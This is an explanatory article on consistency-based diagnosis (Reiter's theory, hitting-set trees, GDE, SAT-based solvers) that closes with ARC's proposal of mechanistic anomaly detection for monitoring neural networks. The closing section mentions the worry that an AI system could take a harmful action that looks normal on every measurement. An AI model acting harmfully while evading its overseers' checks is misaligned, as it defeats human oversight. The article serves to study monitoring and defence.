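# Consistency-based diagnosis and mechanistic anomaly detection

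## Describing a device by how it works when nothing is wrong

Consistency-based diagnosis is a way of finding the faulty parts of a device. The diagnostician, usually a computer program, starts from a description of how the device works when all its parts are sound, and assumes that they are. If the observed behaviour contradicts that assumption, the program drops it for as few parts as it takes to remove the contradiction, and those parts become the suspects. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) set out the method as a theory in formal logic. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) independently reached much the same account through work on a program for troubleshooting digital circuits. The two papers were published one after the other in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

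Mechanistic anomaly detection is a much newer proposal, for neural networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, introduced it in 2022. Researchers would first explain why a trained network usually behaves as it does, then flag any input on which the behaviour arises in a way the explanation does not cover, even if the output looks ordinary. ARC's 2022 post cites no literature on diagnosis, but the two methods are similar in structure because both need an account of normal working before anyone can detect a departure from it. In diagnosis that account is a set of logical sentences, which fits on half a page for a small device.

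### Symptom rules and device descriptions

MYCIN, the classic diagnostic program of the 1970s, contained no account of normal function. It dealt with septicaemia and meningitis, and its builders filled it with what experienced physicians knew about which findings go with which infections. *Symbolic diagnosis and its formalisation* (Lucas, 1997) says that such knowledge is usually called "empirical associations". Reiter's theory uses no empirical associations, which for a circuit would be rules that a certain misbehaviour means, nine times in ten, that a certain part has failed.

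Somebody has to have seen a device's faults before anyone can write symptom rules for them. Lucas points out that a newly made device has no record of failures, so diagnosis has to rely on how the device ought to work. Even when people know the faults, listing them all can take more work than describing normal behaviour once. The two approaches differ in the knowledge that the builder has to supply. The rule format itself is not the limitation, because, as Lucas notes, a sufficiently expressive rule language can implement any diagnostic system, including one that reasons from structure.

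The alternative Davis (1983) had in mind in *Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning* was the skill of an engineer who can troubleshoot a machine from its schematics without having seen it before. He called this reasoning "from first principles", and by 1987 several programs did some of it.

The earliest system of this kind that Reiter credits is LOCAL, the diagnostic component of a system for teaching electronics. In the memo behind it, *Local Methods for Localizing Faults in Electronic Circuits*, de Kleer (1976) propagated measured values through a circuit by making assumptions about its components. When two propagations gave values for the same quantity, their assumptions could be used to infer which components might be faulty. Because measurements have errors and components have tolerances, de Kleer propagated ranges instead of single numbers, which made the theory considerably messier. Reiter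 also credits this work with the idea of a conflict, a set of components that cannot all be working normally, on which the later algorithms depend.

Davis diagnosed digital circuits by simulating forward from the inputs to find the expected behaviour and inferring backward from the outputs to find what must actually have happened. Suppose an OR gate should receive 0 and 1 and output 1, but it outputs 0. Either the gate has failed, or it is sound and both its inputs were 0. The first input was expected to be 0, so it needs no further investigation. The second should have been a 1 from an AND gate, so if the OR gate is sound, the fault must lie in the AND gate or something before it. Davis treats any departure from the expected behaviour as a failure, so the method does not need a list of the ways an AND gate can break.

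This procedure assumed a single broken part, but Davis gives an example in which no single part could explain all the errors. A six-bit adder gave 36 for 21 + 19, which any of three parts could have caused. It also gave 4 for 1 + 19, which only two other parts could have caused. Davis's program then dropped a different assumption, that the wiring matched the schematic, and searched for a stray connection between neighbouring pins. Davis, Shrobe and colleagues (1982), in *Diagnosis Based on Description of Structure and Function*, had already argued that assumptions about faults should be explicit, separate from the troubleshooting mechanism, and open to retraction.

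Genesereth's program DART added logic to this approach. It used a description of the device in first-order logic (the standard logic of predicates, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists"), from which a theorem prover derived the candidate faults, along with tests to tell them apart. The field still lacked a definition of a diagnosis that covered several faults at once. De Kleer and Williams remark that earlier model-based work had concentrated on finding one faulty component that explained every symptom.

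### The multiplier-adder device

Reiter uses a small circuit that Davis had introduced, as do de Kleer and Williams. Its three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) feed a pair of adders (A1 and A2). Of the five inputs, A, D and E are set to 3, while B and C are set to 2. The outputs F and G can be read, but nobody has measured the internal values X, Y and Z.

| Component | Inputs | Output | Value if all is well | Observed |
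|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | A = 3, C = 2 | X | 6 | – |
| M2 | B = 2, D = 3 | Y | 6 | – |
| M3 | C = 2, E = 3 | Z | 6 | – |
| A1 | X, Y | F | 12 | 10 |
| A2 | Y, Z | G | 12 | 12 |

One output is wrong and the other is right. Note that M2 feeds both adders, which turns out to matter.

Reiter defines a *system* as a pair, (SD, COMPONENTS). COMPONENTS is a finite set of names, here {M1, M2, M3, A1, A2}. SD, the system description, is a set of first-order sentences. Some of them state what each part is, for instance MULTIPLIER(M1). Others give the wiring: out(M1) = in1(A1) means that the output of M1 is the first input of A1. There are axioms for ordinary arithmetic. And there is one sentence for each kind of component, giving its normal behaviour. For multipliers it is

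MULTIPLIER(m) ∧ ¬AB(m) → out(m) = in1(m) × in2(m)

In words, if m is a multiplier and is not abnormal, then its output is the product of its two inputs. The predicate AB is short for "abnormal", and the whole theory depends on it. The implication runs only one way, so it places no constraint on the output of an abnormal multiplier, which could be 4, 600, or even the correct product. Such a description can also include known ways of failing, but it doesn't have to. De Kleer and Williams make the same point about their own program, which needs only models of correctly working parts.

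The scheme can also describe things other than circuits. One of Reiter's examples is that an adult's heart beats between 70 and 90 times a minute unless it is abnormal. But someone must list in advance the components that might fail. Reiter concedes that his theory therefore doesn't cover Davis's stray connections, because a wire that should not exist would not be on the list.

Reiter borrowed AB from John McCarthy, who was using it to express common-sense facts in logic. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy (1984) writes "birds can fly" as the rule that a bird flies if it is not abnormal in a certain respect. The rule does not apply to ostriches, which are abnormal in that respect. McCarthy attached the predicate to *aspects* of a thing because everything is abnormal in some way, and a bird that cannot fly should still count as normally feathered.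 Reiter attaches it to the whole component, which is coarser but loses little because a multiplier has only one function in this description.

An *observation* (OBS) is also a finite set of first-order sentences. For this device, it consists of the input values and the outputs out(A1) = 10 and out(A2) = 12.

Now assume that all five components are normal, by adding ¬AB(M1), ¬AB(M2), ¬AB(M3), ¬AB(A1) and ¬AB(A2) to the description and the observation. M1 is normal, so X = 3 × 2 = 6. M2 is normal, so Y = 2 × 3 = 6. A1 is normal, so F = 6 + 6 = 12. But the observation contains F = 10, and arithmetic does not allow 10 = 12. The whole set of sentences

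SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(M1), ¬AB(M2), ¬AB(M3), ¬AB(A1), ¬AB(A2)}

is therefore inconsistent: no possible state of affairs makes all of it true. Something has to go. In troubleshooting, as de Kleer and Williams put it, one presumes that the model is correct and blames the artifact. (A scientist testing a theory presumes the reverse.) So SD stays, and OBS stays, and what goes is some of the assumptions of normality.

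### Retracting as little as possible

Dropping all five assumptions restores consistency, because no behaviour can contradict the description if every component may be abnormal. The resulting diagnosis is that the whole device is broken. Reiter excludes this with his Principle of Parsimony, under which a diagnosis may not include any component that could be left out.

The formal definition follows directly. A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components such that

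SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c in COMPONENTS but not in Δ}

is consistent. Take the members of Δ to be abnormal and everything else to be normal; if this fits the description and the observation, and no smaller set contained in Δ would also do, then Δ is a diagnosis. Later writers wanted the bare word for non-minimal sets as well, and "minimal diagnosis" is the clearer name for what Reiter defined.

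The device has four minimal diagnoses: {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. If M1 is abnormal, it may have output 4, which would make F = 4 + 6 = 10 and leave G unchanged. If A1 is abnormal, it received 6 and 6 and added them incorrectly.

A fault in M2 alone cannot explain the observations, even though M2 also feeds A1. If everything else is normal, then X = 6, and F = 10 forces Y = 4. But A2 adds Y to Z = 6, so G would be 10, and the observed G is 12. A fault in M2 can therefore explain F only if a second fault offsets the error at G. Either M3 put out 8, or A2 added 4 and 6 and got 12.

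{M2, M3} counts as minimal because neither M2 nor M3 alone restores consistency, even though a repair person would be unlikely to start with a pair of faults that cancel out. A set is minimal if it restores consistency and no proper subset of it does, regardless of how many members it has or how probable the faults are. Reiter does think single faults are more likely, because components normally fail independently, but that judgement is not part of the definition.

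Under this definition, if the observation is consistent with every component being normal, the only diagnosis is the empty set. If SD and OBS contradict each other even without the normality assumptions, there is no diagnosis. Once the normal components are fixed, the abnormality of the rest can be deduced. For example, if M2, M3, A1 and A2 are normal, then Y = 6 and F = 10 give X = 4, and AB(M1) follows. Reiter can therefore drop the AB(c) sentences from the definition and require only a minimal Δ for which the normality assumptions outside Δ are consistent with SD and OBS.

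### Conclusions that a new observation can overturn

In ordinary logic, which is monotonic, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. Diagnosis is *nonmonotonic*, meaning that new information can cancel old conclusions. Before anyone reads the outputs, it is reasonable to conclude that all five components are normal and that F will be 12. Reading F = 10 adds a premise, and that conclusion must be withdrawn. In the 1980s AI researchers were developing several logics for this kind of reasoning, and Reiter shows that his theory of diagnosis fits exactly into one of them, default logic, which he had devised himself.

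A *default* is a rule for drawing a conclusion when there is no evidence against it. Diagnosis needs only one default for each component c: if it is consistent to suppose ¬AB(c), conclude ¬AB(c). A *default theory* is a set of defaults together with a set of facts, which here is SD ∪ OBS.

The default rules can conflict. With F = 10, the defaults for M1, M2 and A1 cannot all be applied together, though any two of them can. An *extension* contains the facts, a set of default conclusions consistent with them, and everything that follows logically from both. The set must be maximal, meaning that adding any other default conclusion would cause a contradiction. A default theory may have several extensions, each giving one coherent picture of the situation.

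By Reiter's Theorem 6.1, the extensions of this default theory correspond one to one with the diagnoses. Reiter says that a diagnosis Δ *predicts* a sentence if the sentence follows from SD and OBS, assuming that the components in Δ are abnormal and all others are normal. Each extension is the set of all sentences that some diagnosis predicts, and every such set is an extension. The proof is short because keeping a maximal set of normality assumptions means giving up a minimal set. The device has four diagnoses, so its default theory has four extensions, which differ in the values they give inside the circuit.

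| Diagnosis | Components still assumed normal | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {M1} | M2, M3, A1, A2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| {A1} | M1, M2, M3, A2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {M2, M3} | M1, A1, A2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| {M2, A2} | M1, M3, A1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

McCarthy's own logic, circumscription, handles the same situation a little differently. According to *Circumscription*, it formalises the way people often jump to the conclusion that the only things with some property are the ones they can show to have it. Applied to AB, this means making as few things abnormal as the facts permit, which is the Principle of Parsimony again. Where the facts leave a choice open, circumscription yields a disjunction of the alternatives. McCarthy notes that, without one further axiom, his birds come out as abnormal in one respect or another. For the device, the result would be that M1 is abnormal, or A1 is, or M2 is together with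 either M3 or A2. Default logic keeps the alternatives apart as separate extensions, which suits a diagnostician who wants to consider them one at a time.

In either logic, the assumption ¬AB(c) can be a conjecture, held until something contradicts it, rather than a statistical claim that parts of this type rarely fail. McCarthy's list of seven uses for nonmonotonic reasoning includes both making conjectures and substituting for unknown probabilities. The definition of a diagnosis requires only a conjecture.

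A single observation can rule out every current diagnosis, as a case that Reiter works through shows. Suppose a probe on the output of M2 reads Y = 5. Two of the four diagnoses predicted 6 and the other two predicted 4, so the reading rules out all four. M2 must be abnormal, because 2 × 3 is not 5. With Y = 5, an F of 10 needs X = 5, so either M1 or A1 is also abnormal. Similarly, a G of 12 needs Z = 7, so either M3 or A2 is abnormal. The four new diagnoses are therefore {M1, M2, M3}, {M1, M2, A2}, {A1, M2, M3} and {A1, M2, A2}. Before the probe, a fault in M1 or A1 alone could explain the outputs, but now either explanation also requires faults in M2 and in one of M3 or A2.

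## Computing minimal diagnoses from contradictions

The definition of a minimal diagnosis already suggests a procedure. List the sets of components in order of size, starting with the empty set, and for each one test whether the description and the observation allow everything outside it to be normal. Five components need at most 32 tests. Larger devices are another matter, as Stern, Kalech and colleagues, in *Exploring the Duality in Conflict-Directed Model-Based Diagnosis* (2012), illustrate with a system of 1,000 components whose smallest diagnosis has five members. Before reaching it, the program has to rule out every set of four, and there are about 41 billion of those. (The paper's own figure, more than 10¹¹, is too high.)

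Reiter, like de Kleer and Williams, avoids most of this work by starting from the contradictions. Each contradiction depends on assuming that particular components are normal, so it narrows down where the fault can be.

### The two conflicts in the multiplier-adder device

Reiter defines a conflict as a set of components {c1, …, ck} for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c1), …, ¬AB(ck)}

is inconsistent. At least one member of a conflict must therefore be abnormal. A conflict is minimal if no proper subset of it is also a conflict.

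The prediction F = 12 depends only on the assumptions that M1, M2 and A1 are normal. Since F is actually 10, {A1, M1, M2} is one conflict. It is minimal because dropping any one of these assumptions removes the contradiction.

The output G yields another conflict, even though its reading of 12 matches the earlier prediction. We can also predict G from the observed F = 10. If M1 is normal, X = 6. If A1 is normal too, X + Y = 10, so Y = 4. If M3 is normal, Z = 6, and if A2 is normal, G = 4 + 6 = 10. The reading is 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is a conflict. It does not include M2, because we derived this value of Y from the output of A1 and not from the multiplier that produces Y.

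De Kleer and Williams point out that a measurement can agree with one prediction and still contradict another. They also note that the inference runs backward through A1, which no physical adder can do. A program can do this because the adder's description is an equation between three values, which the program can solve for whichever one is missing.

Adding a component to a conflict gives another conflict, since extra assumptions cannot remove a contradiction. The device has five conflicts, and each of the other three adds components to one of these two.

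Every diagnosis has to include at least one member of each conflict. A1 and M1 belong to both, so {A1} and {M1} are diagnoses. If A1 and M1 are both normal, only M2 can account for {A1, M1, M2}. That leaves {A1, A2, M1, M3} to explain, which requires A2 or M3 as well. The remaining diagnoses are therefore {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. (Example 5.6 in Reiter's paper prints {A2, M3} in place of {A2, M2}. That cannot be right, because if A1, M1 and M2 were all normal, F would be 12.)

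### Why diagnoses are minimal hitting sets

A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if no proper subset is also a hitting set. By Reiter's Theorem 4.4, a set Δ is a diagnosis, in his minimal sense, exactly when it is a minimal hitting set for the collection of conflicts. In the proof, N denotes the set of components outside Δ.

Suppose first that Δ is a diagnosis. Then the components in N can all be normal together, so N contains no conflict. Every conflict must therefore have a member in Δ, which makes Δ a hitting set. Take any component c in Δ. Because Δ is minimal, assuming that c is normal along with N produces a contradiction, so N with c added is a conflict. The only member of Δ in that conflict is c, so Δ without c would not hit it. Since this is true for every c in Δ, Δ is a minimal hitting set.

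Conversely, suppose that Δ is a minimal hitting set, and let N be the set of components outside Δ. Every conflict has a member in Δ, so N is not a conflict, and all of N can be normal. For each c in Δ, some conflict has c as its only member in Δ, since otherwise Δ without c would still be a hitting set. The other members of that conflict are in N, so assuming that c is normal along with N would be contradictory. No component can therefore be removed from Δ, so Δ is a diagnosis.

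Hitting the minimal conflicts is enough, because any set that hits a conflict also hits every larger conflict that contains it. For single faults, the theorem reduces to an intersection, because {c} is a diagnosis if and only if c belongs to every conflict. Davis's program intersected the conflicts it had found and then tested each remaining component, and Reiter's theorem explains why that works.

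Stern and colleagues add that, conversely, the minimal conflicts are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal diagnoses. To hit {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}, a set must contain A1, M1 and either M2 or both A2 and M3. The minimal hitting sets are therefore the original minimal conflicts, {A1, M1, M2} and {A1, A2, M1, M3}. Their algorithm uses the diagnoses found so far to guide the search for conflicts, and the conflicts found so far to guide the search for diagnoses.

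### Reiter's hitting-set tree

Reiter's algorithm builds a tree from the root down, obtaining conflicts from a theorem prover as it needs them rather than starting with a list. Each edge is labeled with a component. The set of labels on the path from the root to a node n, written H(n), is the hypothesis tested at that node.

At node n, the algorithm calls the prover to check whether all components outside H(n) could be normal together. If so, the algorithm marks the node with a tick and draws no edges below it. If not, the prover returns a conflict made up of components outside H(n). The algorithm labels the node with this conflict and draws one edge downward for each member, because at least one of them must be abnormal too. A prover that works by deriving contradictions can supply the conflict simply by recording which normality assumptions it used.

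For the multiplier-adder device, one run goes as follows.

| Path from the root | Components assumed normal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (root) | all five | conflict {A1, M1, M2} |
| A1 | A2, M1, M2, M3 | tick: diagnosis {A1} |
| M1 | A1, A2, M2, M3 | tick: diagnosis {M1} |
| M2 | A1, A2, M1, M3 | conflict {A1, A2, M1, M3} |
| M2, A1 | no call | closed: contains {A1} |
| M2, A2 | A1, M1, M3 | tick: diagnosis {A2, M2} |
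| M2, M1 | no call | closed: contains {M1} |
| M2, M3 | A1, A2, M1 | tick: diagnosis {M2, M3} |

The run calls the prover six times. The first call is enough to determine whether anything is wrong, and the other five are used to find out where.

The algorithm works through the tree breadth first, finishing each level before starting the next, so it finds diagnoses in order of size. A user who considers more than two simultaneous faults too improbable to investigate can stop after the second level. Breadth-first order also lets the algorithm close a node as soon as its hypothesis contains a set that already has a tick, since no diagnosis below that node can be minimal.

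Reiter assumes each call to the prover takes a great deal of computation, so most of his other rules reduce the number of calls. If the algorithm already has a conflict with no member in H(n), it reuses that conflict as the label. If two nodes have the same hypothesis, it closes one of them. The last rule handles non-minimal conflicts. Suppose the prover had first returned {A1, A2, M1, M2} and later {A1, M1, M2}. The smaller conflict makes the A2 edge under the larger one redundant, so the algorithm removes that edge and everything below it.

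Reiter's procedure calls the prover while it builds the hitting sets, instead of finding every contradiction first, because a prover can derive the same contradiction in many slightly different ways, all involving the same components. Each call requests a conflict that avoids H(n), so no two calls return the same one. On another of his examples, a binary full adder with five gates, the algorithm computes only two of the ten conflicts. (Reiter's total of twelve appears to count two of them twice.) Any sound and complete prover will work, such as a program specialised in Boolean equations.

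### A diagnosis lost in pruning

Reiter's published algorithm can miss diagnoses when the prover returns conflicts that are not minimal, as Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed in 1989 in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*. Their example has four components, a, b, c and d, and the prover returns {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}, in that order. The minimal conflicts are {b} and {a, c}, so the algorithm should find two diagnoses, {a, b} and {b, c}.

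The root is labelled {a, b}. The edge for a leads to a node labelled {b, c}, and the edge for b leads to one labelled {a, c}. Following a and then b gives the hypothesis {a, b}, which the algorithm marks with a tick. Following b and then a gives the same hypothesis, so the algorithm closes that node as a duplicate. Following b and then c gives {b, c}, which also gets a tick.

The path through a and c still has an unhit conflict, {b, d}, and one level further down, at a, c, d, the prover returns {b}. This is a proper subset of the root's label {a, b}, so the a edge at the root becomes redundant. The algorithm removes that edge and its whole subtree, including the ticked node for {a, b}. It had already closed the duplicate on the other side of the tree because the ticked node existed, so only {b, c} is left.

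Each pruning rule is sound on its own, and the loss comes from combining them. The loss is hard to notice because, as the survey *The minimal hitting set generation problem* (2016) observes, the sets that the algorithm does return are always minimal hitting sets.

Greiner and colleagues also found that Reiter's summary of the algorithm omits a step that his text describes. When a smaller conflict makes an edge redundant, the node above that edge must take the smaller conflict as its new label. Without this step, the algorithm can miss the only diagnosis, {a, b}, for the conflicts {a, b}, {a} and {b}, because {b} removes the root's a edge and {a} then removes the root's b edge.

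Their repair replaces the tree with a directed acyclic graph, in which a node can have several parents. When a path reaches a hypothesis that already has a node, the algorithm draws an edge to that node instead of creating and closing a duplicate. Pruning deletes a node only if it has no remaining parents. In the example, the node for {a, b} has parents on both sides of the graph, so it remains after pruning removes the root's a edge.

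The proof that no diagnosis is lost has three steps. First, the basic procedure without pruning finds every minimal hitting set, whatever order the conflicts come in. Second, pruning with relabelling produces the same graph as if the smaller conflict had come up earlier. Third, closing a node is harmless because any hitting set found below it would contain one already marked with a tick.

Using only minimal conflicts also avoids the problem. Reiter had already noted that no edge then becomes redundant, so the faulty combination cannot arise. *DynamicHS* (2020) builds its trees this way, calling a routine such as QuickXPlain to find a minimal conflict for each node. But finding minimal conflicts takes extra computation, and it is not obvious in advance that this is worthwhile.

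### The General Diagnostic Engine

De Kleer and Williams's program, the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), also works from conflicts to diagnoses, but it computes the consequences of the observations only once and records what each consequence depends on. It does this with an *assumption-based truth maintenance system*, which stores each value with its *environments*, the smallest sets of assumptions that suffice to derive it. Each assumption is that a particular component works normally, so X = 6 with the environment {M1} means that X is 6 if M1 is normal. Measured values have the empty environment, because they hold no matter which components are broken.

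Before the outputs are measured, GDE derives X = 6 from {M1}, Y = 6 from {M2} and Z = 6 from {M3}, then F = 12 from {A1, M1, M2} and G = 12 from {A2, M2, M3}. The reading F = 10 contradicts the predicted 12, so {A1, M1, M2} is a conflict, and GDE derives nothing further from that environment or any that contains it. It still derives X = 4 and Y = 4 from the smaller environments {A1, M2} and {A1, M1}, and then G = 10 from {A1, A2, M1, M3}. The reading G = 12 contradicts that last prediction, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is the second conflict. The new reading also supports further values inside the circuit, and GDE finishes with this record.

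| Quantity | Value | Environments that support it |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | {A1, M2}; {A1, A2, M3} |
| X | 6 | {M1} |
| Y | 4 | {A1, M1} |
| Y | 6 | {M2}; {A2, M3} |
| Z | 6 | {M3}; {A2, M2} |
| Z | 8 | {A1, A2, M1} |

The table shows the conflicts. X cannot be both 4 and 6, so M1, A1 and M2 cannot all be normal, and M1, A1, A2 and M3 cannot all be normal either. The record also gives the consequences of measuring X, Y or Z next. GDE combines these consequences with failure probabilities to choose a measurement.

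GDE updates its diagnoses, which de Kleer and Williams call minimal *candidates*, each time a conflict arrives. At the start the only candidate is the empty set, meaning that everything works. The conflict {A1, M1, M2} rules it out, so GDE replaces it with {A1}, {M1} and {M2}. GDE keeps {A1} and {M1} after the next conflict, {A1, A2, M1, M3}, because they already hit it. {M2} does not, so GDE extends it by each member of the conflict, giving {A1, M2}, {A2, M2}, {M1, M2} and {M2, M3}. It then deletes {A1, M2} and {M1, M2} because they contain the smaller candidates {A1} and {M1}. The four remaining candidates are the ones that Reiter's tree produced.

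Each new measurement can raise or lower the number of minimal candidates, but a candidate that GDE has eliminated never returns. This makes the method convenient for troubleshooting, where the diagnostician repeatedly takes a measurement and checks which candidates remain.

GDE keeps the record manageable in two ways. It always carries out inferences with smaller environments first, which ensures that the conflicts it finds are minimal. It also never repeats an inference, because a change in what supports one value passes automatically to everything derived from it. In principle, the number of environments is still exponential in the number of components. De Kleer and Williams rely on the empirical fact that circuit designers deliberately limit which components interact, so most combinations of components have no joint consequences worth storing.

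GDE and Reiter's tree algorithm behave differently when inference is incomplete. GDE can miss a conflict and so keep candidates it should have eliminated, though it never eliminates one wrongly. In an example from Stern and colleagues, the minimal conflicts are {C1, C2} and {C3, C4}. A program that finds only {C1, C2} will propose {C1}, which is not a diagnosis. Reiter's algorithm would test {C1} with a complete prover before accepting it, and would then find {C3, C4}.

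### What is hard to compute

No procedure can decide consistency in every case in full first-order logic, so Reiter puts the word "algorithm" in quotation marks. Consistency is decidable for Boolean circuits and linear electronic circuits, where a program only has to determine whether a set of equations has a solution, although running time is still a problem.

Stern and colleagues describe finding the minimal conflicts and computing the minimal hitting sets as two NP-hard problems in conflict-based diagnosis. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Once the conflicts are known, it is easy to find one minimal hitting set by starting with all the components and discarding them one at a time, keeping any whose removal would leave a conflict unhit. Finding a hitting set with the fewest possible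 members is NP-hard. Listing all the minimal hitting sets may be impractical because there are too many. For example, twenty conflicts of two components each, with none in common, have 2²⁰ minimal hitting sets, or slightly over a million.

Even a short list of minimal hitting sets can take a long time to compute. *Minimal-to-Maximal Conversion Search Is Not Output-Polynomial* (2026) constructs families of problems in which the number of minimal hitting sets grows only polynomially with the number of elements, while the running time of MMCS, an algorithm for enumerating them, grows exponentially in its default configuration. According to the 2016 survey, no formal complexity analysis was known for the corrected version of Reiter's algorithm, although the algorithm is widely studied and easy to implement.

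Several programs give up guarantees for speed. Conflict-directed A*, which Stern and colleagues compare their method against, gets conflicts from a truth maintenance system that runs in polynomial time. That system can miss conflicts and return ones that are not minimal, so the program has to check every candidate and may not find all the minimal diagnoses. SAFARI uses randomised local search and can handle far larger models, but it guarantees neither the smallest diagnosis nor a complete list. Stern and colleagues' method still guarantees completeness, and they report finding smallest diagnoses with as many as 12 faulty components. Outside diagnosis, *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) uses a greedy method to choose which claims to delete from a contradictory collection. The number it deletes to break the conflicts found so far is within a logarithmic factor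 of the minimum.

### Current solvers on benchmark circuits

Most recent work uses solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which search for an assignment of true and false to variables that makes a formula true. Diagnosis fits a variant called MaxSAT, in which the solver must satisfy every hard clause of the formula and as many soft clauses as it can. The hard clauses contain the system description and the observation, and each component c has one soft clause, ¬AB(c). The solver therefore declares as few components abnormal as possible, so its answer is a smallest diagnosis.

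Smallest is a stricter requirement than minimal. If the multiplier-adder device were encoded this way, with its numbers in binary, the solver would return {A1} or {M1}. It would not return {A2, M2}, which is minimal but has two members. To find every minimal diagnosis, a program has to list the minimal sets of soft clauses whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, which the SAT literature calls *minimal correction subsets*. The counterparts of minimal conflicts are called *minimal unsatisfiable subsets*.

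A second approach, *implicit hitting sets*, is close to Reiter's own procedure, and Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2017) trace it back to him in *Model Based Diagnosis of Multiple Observations with Implicit Hitting Sets*. The program computes a minimal hitting set of the conflicts found so far and calls a SAT solver to test it. If the test succeeds, the set is a diagnosis, and the program excludes it from further search. If the test fails, the solver returns a new conflict, which the program adds to the others. *Trust a Few* (2026) applies the same loop to security protocols, with a protocol verifier in place of the SAT solver. The conflicts there are minimal attacks, and the hitting sets are minimal ways of stopping all of them.

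Ignatiev and colleagues studied systems that fail many tests, as buggy software often does. Diagnosing each failure separately and combining the results can be slow, because a single test may have a huge number of diagnoses. They constructed formulas for which only one diagnosis fits all the tests, but all but one of the tests have over a million diagnoses each when a size parameter k is 10. Their program found the single diagnosis for all 1,140 formulas and took about 0.1 seconds on the largest. Two tools that listed every diagnosis test by test finished 177 and 185 within the 600-second limit.

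One could also put a copy of the system for every test into a single large formula. With 500 tests and k = 2,000, this formula had about 3.3 million variables and took just over 6 seconds to solve, compared with half a second for the hitting-set loop. The paper calls these results preliminary, and its formulas were designed to expose the weakness of separate analysis, so the timings are weak evidence about real circuits.

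Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations*, compared the two joint approaches on circuits from ISCAS85, a standard collection of Boolean circuits with between a handful and a few thousand gates. They made 12,147 faulty versions of these circuits, each with 1 to 50 injected faults and 10 to 50 failing observations. HSD runs the hitting-set loop, optionally shrinking each conflict to a minimal one, while their own tool, CFaults, solves one MaxSAT formula that covers all the observations. The table shows the share of circuits each program solved within 1,800 seconds.

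| Failing observations | HSD | HSD with minimal conflicts | CFaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.7% | 85.6% | 81.6% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| 30 | 78.3% | 77.5% | 71.7% |
| 40 | 78.2% | 78.0% | 70.8% |
| 50 | 75.7% | 76.2% | 68.7% |
| All circuits | 80.1% | 79.7% | 73.8% |

HSD was also generally the faster of the two, but it failed on about one in five circuits when given half an hour for each, on a benchmark that dates from 1985. No run reached the 32-gigabyte memory limit, so the failures were due to lack of time. All three programs succeeded less often with 50 observations than with 10. More observations give more evidence about where the faults are, but each candidate also has to be consistent with all of them.

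The ranking does not hold for software. Given up to an hour for each of 682 faulty student programs in C, CFaults found a valid diagnosis for 70% and HSD for 55%. The results also bear on whether minimal conflicts are worth computing. In its successful runs, HSD needed an average of 105 rounds of the loop when it used conflicts as the solver returned them, and 7 when it minimised them first. But minimising took about 98% of the computing time in the successful runs, and the version that did it solved four fewer programs.

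## Flagging a network input that the usual explanation does not cover

All the diagnostic programs above start from a human-written description of how each component works. Nobody can write such a description for a trained neural network, because its developers have only its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and its observed behavior. ARC proposes deriving an explanation of the network's normal behavior from the weights, then checking each new input against it.

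ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), by its founder Paul Christiano, states the problem in terms of a function f, a trusted set of inputs D and a new input x*. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a network to report what it knows.) The function f runs the network on an input and returns a number that describes some property of the output. It might return 1 if the network predicts that a camera will show a diamond still in its vault, and 0 otherwise. On D, where people take the network's behaviour to be acceptable, f(x) varies around its mean E[f]. ARC wants to know how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that cause the variation on D, and how much from something new.

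### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for things with unusual measurements. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu, who worked on mechanistic anomaly detection at ARC, gave the example of a factory that rejects any widget several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Xu worries that a harmful action by an AI system may look normal on every measurement anyone can take, so he wants to detect anomalies in the reasoning that led to it.

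A network may process an unusual input in its usual way. For example, a network that has learned to add may use the same method on two numbers larger than any in its training data. Xu would not want a detector to flag this input.

Paul Christiano (2022), in comments on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, describes a circuit that shows the difference between an unusual input and an unusual reason for an output. The circuit takes two numbers, x and n, and outputs 1 if xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. This always happens when n is prime. It also happens for certain composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Suppose that every n in the trusted set is a prime below 1,000. The number 561 doesn't stand out as an input, and the circuit outputs 1 as usual, but it does so because of a coincidental relationship among the factors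 of 561. A prime with a hundred digits would be far outside the trusted set, but the circuit would output 1 for the usual reason, that n is prime.

A detector for this circuit is possible because fast methods can tell primes from Carmichael numbers. Christiano knew of no case where two clearly distinct mechanisms gave the same output and no efficient method could tell them apart. But he had no general argument that such a method must exist, and he asked for counterexamples.

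### Heuristic explanations

ARC wants a mechanistic explanation of a network's behaviour, which accounts for the behaviour using only the weights and the distribution of inputs. It sets aside what it calls teleological explanations, such as that a network predicts accurately because its developers trained it to, since the weights determine what the network does regardless of how they were produced.

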